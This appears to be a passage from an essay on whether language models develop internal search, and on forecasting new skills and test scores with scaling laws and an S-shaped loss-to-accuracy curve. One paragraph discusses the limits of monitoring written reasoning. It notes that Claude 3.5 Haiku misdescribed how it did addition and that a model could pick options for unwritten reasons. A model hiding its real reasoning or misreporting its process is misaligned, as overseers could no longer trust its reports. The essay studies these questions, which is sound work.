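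Everything in the lower two rows depends on recognising mistakes. With a poor checker, there would be no good way to choose between the answers from ten attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has produced single models that both generate and evaluate answers, so a search no longer needs a separate checking network. They compare this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which one network proposes moves and judges positions. That network was strong alone, but played much better when a search program used it to look ahead.

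AlphaGo Zero's network could consist entirely of heuristics, and the complete system would still search, because programmers wrote the search around the network. A reasoning model is an intermediate case. No programmer wrote its search procedure, but the candidates and its evaluations of them can appear in text that people can read. So the four steps could all be true of a single pass through a language model while their conclusion is false of the system that people use. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited a result that even a linear next-token predictor, one of the simplest models there is, can in principle carry out any algorithm if it writes out the intermediate steps.

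Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that a system is more likely to develop search if it can store intermediate results, because it no longer has to finish its computation before giving its first output. Written reasoning gives a language model that kind of storage. It also weakens one of their reasons for expecting heuristics, which was that developers use vastly more computation to train a network than to run it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say that running frontier language models often uses substantially more computation than training them, but this is a total over all users, and search depends on how much computation the model can use on one problem.

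Search in written text should be easier to monitor than search inside a network, but the text is not a complete record of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave an inaccurate account of how it did addition. A model could also write out options and choose between them for reasons it doesn't write down.

### Forecasting new skills

Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a skill will appear from how often it helps predict the training text, which requires a good estimate of that frequency. Under the threshold rule, if the estimate is ten times too high, the forecast gives a tenth of the training data the skill needs. If the number of parameters is the limit, the same error underestimates the required network size by a factor of about 8 with α = 0.083, and about 6 with α = 0.34.

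Estimating the frequency is the difficult part. A researcher can search the text for numbered lists to see how often the skill of continuing one would be useful, but can't search for the places where spotting a weak argument would improve a prediction, because that skill may help a little with many different words. Comparing the predictions of a model that has the skill with those of a model that lacks it could help, but only after the skill has appeared, which is too late to forecast it. The method is therefore best suited to narrow skills that are easy to find in the text, and people rarely want to forecast those.

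The priority rule in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* depends on complexity as well as frequency, and nobody can measure the complexity of a skill that no network has yet learned. Frequency is also harder to estimate for a general routine, because it is the sum over all the tasks the routine would handle. A forecaster would therefore need a list of the narrow skills that the routine would replace.

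Researchers who forecast test scores mostly avoid the question of skills. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a two-step method that first fits a scaling law to the loss and then fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−b(L_0 − L))) + d

L is the loss, L_0 is the loss at the middle of the climb in accuracy, b sets how steep the climb is, and a and d set its height and starting level. With a = 1, d = 0, b = 20 and L_0 = 2.0, accuracy is 2% at a loss of 2.2, 50% at 2.0 and 98% at 1.8. If L_0 were 1.9, accuracy at a loss of 2.2 would be 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from 2% on a small test. The method can work well for tasks on which models have begun to improve, but it gives little warning before that.

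It also relies on a stable relation between loss and accuracy. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy levelled off while the loss kept falling, and tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Letting a model reason before it answers can reverse the second pattern, so a curve fitted to direct answers may be a poor predictor of the same model's performance when it reasons.
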